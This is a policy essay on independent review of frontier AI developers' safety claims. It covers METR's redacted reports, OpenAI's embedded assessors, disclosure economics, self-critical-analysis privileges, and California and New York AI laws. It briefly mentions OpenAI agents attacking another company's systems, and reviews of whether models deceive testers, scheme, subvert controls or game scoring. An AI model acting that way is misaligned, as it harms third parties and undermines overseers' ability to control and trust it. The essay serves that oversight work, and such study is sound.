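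Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. By their own subjective estimate, AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Outside reviewers' findings, like developers', can lose their qualifications before they reach the public.

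### What METR could not publish

METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing such information would add to the danger. Withholding it from competitors also benefits Anthropic commercially. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

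The published evidence alone cannot settle whether the acceleration was real. Part of it is a score combining many benchmarks, which METR's main analysis found rising 1.9 times as fast as before. But Brinsa reports that under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the figure could be anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's confidence in the acceleration therefore depended a good deal on material that readers cannot see, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

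Informed people drew different conclusions from the redacted report. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version. Speaking for herself, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest.

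The redactions did less damage because METR was free to describe them. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case similarly recommend that developers say when they are withholding evidence and explain its role in the argument. Readers can then at least see which steps of the argument they have to take on trust.

METR has not always had such terms. They have differed from one engagement to the next, even within 2026.

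| METR's publication | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, covering February and March | Leading internal models at four companies, their raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used them | Decide which private information METR could publish, or leave the project without any announcement |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve the post |
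| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal report and nothing else | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessments of AI research at Anthropic, November | The private report, internal data and staff interviews | Redact private information, although METR could say so |

Only the first of these involved several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto the final report, and METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its information, so a company that disliked METR's findings could have dropped out without readers learning why. METR also said it had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It stood by its conclusions, but in some cases it left out an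 unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

METR (2026) evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. It is hard to think of a good safety reason for involving communications staff, because a security specialist can check a draft for dangerous details and a lawyer can check it for trade secrets.

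Anthropic had a veto over the October review but did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback changed none of their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight and expected future reviews to have different terms. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence somewhat, because readers see only the reviews that a company allowed METR to publish and cannot count any that it blocked.

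### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents attacked another company's systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

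OpenAI announced its first four *embedded assessors*, outsiders who work inside the company, on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) that its own tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets the priorities within the agreed access |
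| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task's scoring | Six weeks from early December, with one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Apollo Research's assignment comes closest to opening an evaluation that the developer relies on. Apollo will examine four claims, the first being that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. It had argued in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that assessors should set out to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly. Checking a claim this way is more demanding than running a few extra tests, because the claim can be wrong even when every test behind it was done competently.

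Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of an outside review. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant reasonable requests.

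If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises this with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. This is a real safeguard, but everyone who can resolve the dispute belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

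OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must also approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks much like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Goodfire may do excellent work for OpenAI's researchers, but the public should not count that work as independent review.

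Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other private information. Apollo's agreement also bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can say publicly when redactions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw, but less so when an assessor finds that a public safety claim lacks support, since people may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

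A more serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that such a model deceives its testers, the board's committee will learn about it under this agreement, but the public will not. These models may be more capable than any OpenAI has released, and outsiders cannot test them for themselves.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish an employee's otherwise unverified warning. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

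Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to discourage employees who have doubts about a release. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

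GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, although Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment for early 2027. None of the four has yet had time to report its findings, so it is too early to say whether the arrangement works.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI will publish its new safety cases. In September the company still called them an aspiration. By 18 November, the date of its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced them as part of its process for moving models from research towards release. Transluce's right to read the documentation is valuable, but it gives only one small team access for six weeks and does not commit OpenAI to publishing anything. If OpenAI keeps the safety cases private, critics will not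 be able to examine them as six part-time reviewers examined DeepMind's.

### Whether the reviews changed anything

Very few reviews of this kind exist so far. METR lists five reviews of written risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, all concerning Anthropic. It also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. Nearly all of this work depended on an invitation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. DeepMind's safety case is the main exception, because anyone with enough time could criticise it once DeepMind published it.

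It is hard to generalise from these reviews because companies that invite reviewers are probably more confident in their work than companies that do not, so their reports may be better than average. The companies with the lowest grades in the AI Safety Index have had far less outside review, so the absence of embarrassing findings about them is very weak evidence that their work is sound.

A sceptic could point out that the reviewers have mostly agreed with the developer about the overall level of risk. METR accepted that the risk was low in both the February and the August reports. In March, METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though it criticised several of the claims behind it. If outside experts keep reaching the developer's conclusion after months of work, the developer's summary may be good enough for most purposes.

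The reviewers' agreement that the risk was low would be more persuasive if they had reached it from the developer's evidence. On the February report, METR relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. On the August report, METR agreed about the risk but disagreed about the threshold. Also, while models really are low-risk, reviewers can be expected to find low risk whether or not the developers' reasoning is sound, and that reasoning will matter most for the first dangerous model.

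The reviews have had some effects. Anthropic agreed to revise its February report, and OpenAI responded to METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The companies might never have got these worthwhile results from their own staff.

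Releases that a company delayed or cancelled because of an outside review are much harder to find. The timing of the reviews makes such cases unlikely. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July appeared almost four months later, and the review of DeepMind's safety case appeared about a year after Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available. A company could also hold back a model after a private warning and never mention it. Readers of the published reviews usually cannot tell whether the company had already decided whether to release the model when the reviewers started work, or what it would have done if they had disagreed.

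## Whether the duty would discourage testing

Most outside reviews so far have happened because a developer published its reasoning or invited someone in. If developers had to open every evaluation they cite, they might become less willing to do either. They might run fewer tests, put less in writing, or keep testing but stop telling the public the results. Outsiders would then know less about the models than they do now.

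Economists have studied a similar problem in ordinary markets, where a seller decides whether to test a product and whether to reveal the result. Their work supports part of the objection, but much depends on how buyers treat a seller that reveals no result.

### Why sellers pay for tests

Suppose a product has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad. Buyers would pay 100 for a product they knew was good and nothing for one they knew was bad, so they will pay 80 for one that nobody has tested. The seller knows no more than the buyers, but can find out with a test that costs 5.

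If the law makes sellers disclose every test result, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, and pay 80. A seller who runs the test has an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of getting nothing. That averages 80, or 75 after paying for the test, so nobody tests. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of this research, gives the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings.

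Now suppose that sellers may hide bad results. If buyers still paid silent sellers 80, a seller could test in secret, then announce a good result and collect 100, or hide a bad one and collect 80. That averages 96, or 91 after the cost of the test, so every seller would test. Buyers would then realise that the silent sellers' products had failed, and would pay them nothing. A seller would have to test and announce a good result to earn anything, and sellers would average 75 after the cost of the test. That is less than the 80 they would earn if the law made them disclose everything and none of them tested.

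The freedom to hide bad results therefore increases testing, but the extra tests may be wasteful. In this example, the test costs 5 and improves no product. A 1985 paper by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed tests that cost nothing. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that making sellers disclose what they learn is better for society. Anyone who uses this research to argue against a duty to disclose has to show that the lost tests would have been useful.

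Safety tests are often useful because a developer can act on a bad result before it releases the model. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) discuss a homeowner who suspects there is water under the house. A surveyor could confirm it, and the owner could then protect the foundations. Shavell had assumed that sellers initially know no more than buyers. Bar-Gill and Porat drop that assumption and find that a duty to disclose the survey can discourage the owners who ought to hire a surveyor from doing so. Without a survey, those owners can sell at the same price as people whose houses are probably dry. A duty to disclose is still better in their basic model, but letting sellers keep the survey private can be better if it leads more of them to make repairs before selling.

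AI developers are often in the homeowner's position. Their engineers may suspect from early results that a model is good at hacking, and a proper test would show which safeguards to strengthen. A rule that led them to skip the test would be harmful even if it made every completed test public.

### What silence is worth

Unlike a rule that covers every test, a duty triggered by citation would let the seller hide a bad result but make it pay to announce a good one. Suppose that opening a test costs the seller 30, counting staff time, lost secrets and any embarrassing mistakes that reviewers find. A seller with a good product then keeps 70 out of 100 after citing the test, and will cite it only if it would earn less than 70 by staying silent.

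*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms with different testing costs, where buyers cannot distinguish a firm that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result. Suppose buyers value a good product at 100 and a bad one at 0, and 50 of 100 sellers find testing too expensive. The other 50 test, and 10 of them get bad results and keep quiet. If untested products are good as often as tested ones, 40 of the 60 silent sellers have good products, so buyers would pay silent sellers about 67. That is between the 0 they would pay for a product they knew was bad and the 80 they would pay for one they knew was untested.

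| What buyers pay a silent seller | What a good product earns if the seller cites the test | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | Cites the test |
| 67 | 70 | Cites the test, but gains too little to repay its cost |
| 80 | 70 | Stays silent |

With an exposure cost of 30, the market could settle with either every seller testing or none. If buyers expect every seller to test, silence is worth nothing, so sellers test and cite their good results. If buyers expect no seller to test, silence is worth 80, and sellers do better by not testing.

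A lower exposure cost would rule out the outcome in which nobody tests. When a seller earns 80 by staying silent and exposure costs *c*, a seller who tests, cites a good result and hides a bad one earns 0.8 × (100 − *c*) + 0.2 × 80 − 5 on average, which is more than 80 if *c* is below about 14. Letting a reviewer read the evidence in confidence could lower the exposure cost enough to preserve testing while keeping the duty.

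A seller who opens a test to scrutiny loses some time and perhaps some secrets, and one whose test was sloppy may also lose the sale. If the duty stopped only sellers with sloppy tests from citing them, it would be working as intended.

Dranove and Jin explain why sellers often don't disclose the quality of their products voluntarily. In theory, the seller of the best product announces its quality, the second-best seller then has to do the same to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on until only the worst seller is silent. In practice, buyers may not pay attention or may draw naive conclusions from silence. For example, restaurants usually did not display their hygiene reports until regulators made them, and hospital patients may stubbornly assume that their own doctors are above average. Cigarette makers had another reason for silence, since a company that advertised a less harmful cigarette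 would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes were harmful. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to advertise that its model is less useful to bioterrorists than a competitor's.

Laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin support the same conclusion. Participants with private information revealed it only when it was favourable, and the other participants were not suspicious enough of silence, according to Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*. These were simple games, and a government or a large hospital buying access to an AI model should be more sceptical. But xAI evidently thought a few weeks of silence would do it little harm when it released Grok 4 without a model card.

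Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a right to hide bad news offers little protection if a buyer can ask "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law requires a truthful answer. A developer could refuse to answer, but a large customer could then buy from another developer.

Punishing sellers for hiding bad news can lead them to disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that sellers disclose less often as the damages for concealment rise, or as buyers become more likely to catch them. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that the risk of a lawsuit over hidden bad news crowds out announcements of good news. A likely reason is that buyers worry less about a silent seller when they expect the law to punish concealment. Marinovic and Varas still think stricter law can be an efficient way to get information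 to investors. A law that made AI developers report alarming results would probably be worthwhile even if it led them to publicise fewer reassuring ones.

Being able to stay silent also affects which tests sellers choose. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who pick their own test and can hide a bad result by claiming that the test produced nothing usable. These sellers tend to favour simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. A regulator could solve this by setting a minimum standard, but opening the test would not, because buyers in the model already learn which test the seller passed. Sellers who already have some good news about their product choose harder tests to set themselves apart.

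### Harm to people who are not buyers

In these models, the people at risk from a bad product are the ones who decide whether to buy it. Losses to anyone else, such as the victims of a cyberattack, do not affect what customers will pay.

Suppose a bad product in the earlier example also causes 50 in damage to bystanders. An untested product then causes them an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10. A test that costs 5 would prevent this loss if the seller withdrew products that failed, so society would benefit from the test. But buyers do not bear the loss, so they still pay 80 for an untested product, and a seller who has to disclose every result still does not test.

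If a danger does not matter to buyers, a reassuring test result does not raise the price they will pay. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts loses nothing if the same model can help a stranger make a pathogen. The model's developer would not pay 30 to cite a biology test to that firm, however good the result. For such dangers, what a developer loses by not citing a test depends on governments, investors and public opinion.

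Liability could make a developer bear these costs. Polinsky and Shavell show that if firms must pay for all the harm their products do, whether or not they were careless, it makes no difference in their basic model whether the law requires disclosure. Buyers know they will receive compensation, and firms still want to know the risk so they can set the right price. If firms pay only when they have been careless, the disclosure rule matters again, because a careful firm pays nothing and its customers need to know the risk. Extending full liability to bystanders would give developers a reason to test regardless of who saw the results. It would be less effective against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the harm from a pandemic.

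Polinsky and Shavell also note that mandatory disclosure would not discourage testing if a government could perfectly control how much firms tested. Real regulators know too little to do this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test flame resistance for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. A law that prescribed AI tests in similar detail would probably leave worse gaps, because models' abilities change every few months.

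AI developers also have reasons to test besides persuading outsiders. OpenAI needed its August tests of Astra to decide whether to restrict its own work on the model, and it could not have designed suitable safeguards without knowing what the model could do. A duty that applied only when a developer cited an evaluation would not remove those reasons. It would also let the company keep an alarming result private, so it would not penalize the company for testing.

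The duty would be most likely to discourage tests that a developer runs mainly to reassure others. It would be even more likely to discourage publication, because the easiest response for a developer that has run the tests anyway is to write a vaguer system card. Google DeepMind did not have to publish its argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme, and publishing it allowed six outsiders to find the gaps. If publication had also meant handing over internal records, DeepMind might have kept the argument to itself or reduced it to a sentence.

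### Courts and candid self-criticism

Judges have heard a version of this objection since at least 1970. The resulting doctrine, the *self-critical analysis privilege*, lets an organisation withhold candid reviews of its own conduct from an opponent in a lawsuit. Unlike the privilege for legal advice, it does not require a lawyer to be involved.

The doctrine began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), a malpractice suit in Washington, D.C., over the death of a patient, Frank Bredice. The plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff meetings at which the hospital's doctors had discussed his death. The judge refused, writing that "constructive professional criticism cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension" that a colleague's suggestion will be used in a lawsuit. A plaintiff could still overcome this protection by showing extraordinary circumstances.

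The judge predicted that disclosure would end these discussions. That seems too strong, because hospitals had to hold such meetings to keep their accreditation. The doctors would probably have kept meeting but said less. Staff at an AI company might similarly stop recording their doubts about a release.

Legislators found the argument persuasive for medicine. All 50 states and the District of Columbia protect doctors' reviews of one another's work to some degree, according to the Federal Bar Association (2013). Companies have had less success getting similar protection for ordinary safety reviews.

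Kevin Dowling was first mate of the *S.S. Independence*, a cruise ship in Hawaii. In December 1988 he slipped on the deck and badly injured his back, and he blamed oil leaking from a defective fitting for the mooring lines. The ship's safety committee had discussed the leak at meetings the year before. His employer gave him heavily redacted excerpts from the minutes of four meetings and withheld the rest as self-critical analysis. The trial judge allowed this, and Dowling lost.

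In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Hawaii, ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes. It held that no such privilege protects routine safety reviews that companies carry out voluntarily before an accident. The judges reasoned that fear of disclosure would rarely stop companies from doing these reviews, because companies want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for being unsafe. They thought it "perverse" to suppose that companies would avoid candid reviews for fear of the lawsuits those reviews were meant to prevent. Car makers had kept testing their cars even after an internal memo comparing costs and safety exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages.

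The court also considered how letting manufacturers withhold safety reviews would affect injured people. The reviews can show what a company knew about a hazard, whether it thought the hazard was dangerous and how quickly it usually made repairs. Without them, injured people would find it very hard to prove that a company had knowingly concealed a danger.

Pre-release tests of an AI model look much more like the safety committee's minutes than like the doctors' review of a death. The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to protecting investigations of past accidents, which disclosure is more likely to inhibit. On that view, OpenAI would have a better case for protecting its internal analysis of the Hugging Face incident than its earlier tests of the models involved. The court also thought it somewhat unfair to make a company give an opponent damaging assessments that the government had ordered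 it to write. Developers could raise that point if a law required them to test.

The judges based their view of companies' motives on common sense and a few examples, and they were thinking of hazards whose victims sue. A developer may worry less about lawsuits when the harm would be hard to trace to its model, or so large that the developer could not pay the damages. The case still makes it hard to argue that safety testing in general depends on secrecy.

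### A privilege for lenders that test themselves

US lending law contains a more carefully designed compromise. A bank can test whether its staff discriminate by sending in pairs of actors with similar finances but different races and comparing how loan officers treat them. The results could help the bank correct any discrimination, but they could also help rejected applicants sue it. In 1996, Congress created a privilege for such *self-tests* to encourage lenders to run them.

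The current rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* applies the privilege to the results, the data the test created and the lender's analysis of them, including drafts. If a test shows that the lender has probably broken the law, the lender keeps the privilege only if it takes suitable corrective action, such as retraining its staff and offering a loan to a customer it wrongly rejected.

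An applicant who sues over discrimination can still find out whether the lender ran a test, when, by what method and how much of its business the test covered. The lender's ordinary loan files are also not privileged. If a court finds that the lender broke the law, or the lender admits it, the applicant or a government agency may use the test results to help determine the penalty or remedy.

The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any of the results to an applicant, a government agency or the public, or uses them to defend itself against a charge of discrimination. Mentioning that it ran a test does not forfeit the privilege, so a bank may say "we test our branches", but if it says "our tests show that we treat everyone equally", its opponents can demand to see the results. This is very close to a duty triggered by citation. Congress combined it with a privilege meant to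 encourage testing, so a rule that opens cited tests can apparently coexist with strong protection for tests that are kept private.

Regulation B also deals with the worry that companies will write less down. Some lenders asked for permission to discard their records if they did not plan to claim the privilege. The Federal Reserve refused in *Equal Credit Opportunity* (1997), which introduced the rules, and made lenders keep the records for 25 months. It reasoned that the law was meant to make lenders correct their mistakes, and that destroying the evidence would not serve that purpose. An AI rule could likewise require developers to keep complete logs of any test that informed a release, whether or not they cited it. This requirement would have less effect on doubts that employees chose never to write down.

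Copying the whole arrangement for AI would be risky. Regulation B stops even government agencies from obtaining a privileged test when they investigate discrimination under the same law. If a developer found that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the harm of keeping that from the government would far outweigh the benefit of a little more testing. A narrower privilege could keep the results out of damages suits while leaving them available to a safety regulator.

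The lending privilege may not have added much testing. When the Federal Reserve wrote the rules, lenders wanted the privilege to also cover reviews of their existing loan files. Bank regulators answered that this would not necessarily lead to more reviews, because most large banks already evaluated themselves in some way without the privilege. They also predicted that banks would share less with their supervisors, since sharing a privileged review would expose it to private lawsuits. The Justice Department wanted to start with a narrow privilege so that its effects could be studied first. The Federal Reserve chose the narrow version and acknowledged that any prediction of the effects was "necessarily imprecise".

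These were predictions, not measurements, by agencies that had an interest in seeing the results. But the banks' existing reviews show that companies can keep examining themselves without a guarantee of secrecy. The comparison with AI is imperfect because banks knew examiners would check their loan files anyway, and most AI developers do not yet face anything similar.

### Reports due on release day

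The duty might make safety reports worse without changing how much testing companies do. Launching a model is already hurried and complicated. If a company cannot release its model until the safety report is done, its staff will be under great pressure to finish on time, even if the report suffers. OpenAI revised Astra's system card twice in the three weeks after the release, though that may show diligence as much as haste. Outside testers can be just as rushed, as the UK institute and Apollo Research were with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

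A model can also do harm before its release, while only the company's staff are using it. Rules that apply only at release may encourage companies to treat models as safe until then, or to keep their most capable models for themselves.

One alternative is to require reports at regular intervals, such as every three months, and to have them cover unreleased models that are much more capable than the public ones. Staff could then plan the work around a known date. The company could hold back some details for a while to avoid revealing a product early. Because the report would be due whether the results were good or bad, a missing report would be easy to notice.

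Regular reports also have a weakness, because a new model may arrive just after one is published. Until the next report, outsiders would have to judge the new model by evidence about its predecessor. That is tolerable if progress is gradual and the safeguards are stronger than the current model requires, for example strong enough for any model the company might plausibly build in the next six months. If AI research is now speeding up as much as METR's November assessment suggests, three months may be too long to wait.

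Requiring a regular report of every test would also recreate the rule in the first example, under which nobody tested. A company that must publish bad results has some reason to avoid tests that might produce them, so the requirement would probably need to come with a separate duty to run certain tests.

Bar-Gill and Porat consider a compromise in which the seller must disclose what it knows, but only after the sale. In the homeowner example, the buyer learns about the water too late to negotiate a lower price but in time to protect the foundations. This gives sellers more reason to investigate than a duty to disclose before the sale would, and it reveals bad news they would otherwise hide. Disclosure shortly after a release could work similarly for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. It would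 help much less with a model that anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

A duty to open cited evaluations need not rush developers much, because opening records takes less work than writing a report. On the day a developer cites a test, it could give a reviewer the logs, the number of runs and the model, all of which it should already have. The reviewer could report findings weeks later. People who had to decide on the first day would still rely on the developer's word, but they would know that someone was checking it.

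## What AI laws and bills require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. None of these laws requires a developer to open an evaluation to outside scrutiny because the developer has cited it. The duties depend mainly on how much computing power went into a model, how much its developer earns, and whether the developer has released it. But California's and New York's laws prohibit misleading claims about catastrophic risk, and under the EU's rules a regulator receives much of the evidence behind a decision to release a model.

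### California's SB 53

In June 2025 a group of academics reported to Governor Gavin Newsom on how California should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their safety practices and outsiders would have ways to check their claims. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, does more to increase publication than to help outsiders check what companies publish.

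SB 53 covers *frontier developers*, which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on *large* frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same thresholds and the same definition of *catastrophic risk*, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. These laws therefore do not cover tests of how a chatbot treats a suicidal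 user or whether hiring software discriminates.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each large frontier developer to publish a *frontier AI framework* that addresses ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the decision to release a model. The developer chooses its own thresholds, but the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. The risk of a fine gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

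A developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish all of this in a system card. It could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part, unless its framework promised outside testing.

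The framework also explains how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card of its own. If it was only GPT-5.4 Thinking with more computing power, OpenAI could reasonably say that it didn't need a separate report.

The duty to summarise can also leave selective testing undisclosed. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its framework. The developer that ran five versions of a safety test and passed only one would break the law by omitting the four failures if its framework called for all five versions. If the framework called for only one, the developer could describe the other four as exploratory research and leave them out.

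Under a separate rule, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The rule covers statements in blog posts and interviews as well as system cards. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that announced the one pass while knowing about the four failures would struggle to meet both conditions.

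SB 53's ban on misleading claims is the closest the law comes to a duty triggered by reliance, because it applies only when the developer makes a claim. But it does not require the developer to show anyone the tests. To see them, the state's attorney general would have to suspect that the claim was misleading, bring a case and seek the records.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty only for large ones. A company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue could break the rule without facing that penalty. Large developers face up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

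Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The description is useful because readers learn that something is missing. But the duty to keep information covers only what the developer redacted, so a developer that publishes a short summary with nothing to redact has no duty under this provision to keep the test logs behind it.

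Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office therefore receives only the developer's own account of these risks. The public cannot obtain the summaries through the state's public records law (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025).

### New York's dropped duty to keep test records

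The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally required large developers to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep the records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained almost the same duty.

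The act required the developer to keep test records but gave outsiders no right to read them. The attorney general could demand the developer's safety protocol with almost no redactions, but the act provided no similar access to the test records. Those records could still have mattered a great deal in a later investigation or lawsuit. For the 30 failed attacks on a replica network, for example, the developer would have had to keep a record of the time limit, the tools and the prompts.

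New York has since removed that duty. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to change it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was to the bill as a whole, so it does not explain why the legislature removed this duty. The most likely reason is that California had no equivalent, and the amendments were meant to align the two laws.

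The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with one very close to SB 53. The replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, omits the original ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Earlier drafts had also included third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

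The amended act is stricter in one respect. The original prohibited only knowingly false or misleading statements and omissions, and only in connection with the documents it required. The new version prohibits any materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even if the developer didn't know it was misleading. Like California's law, it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

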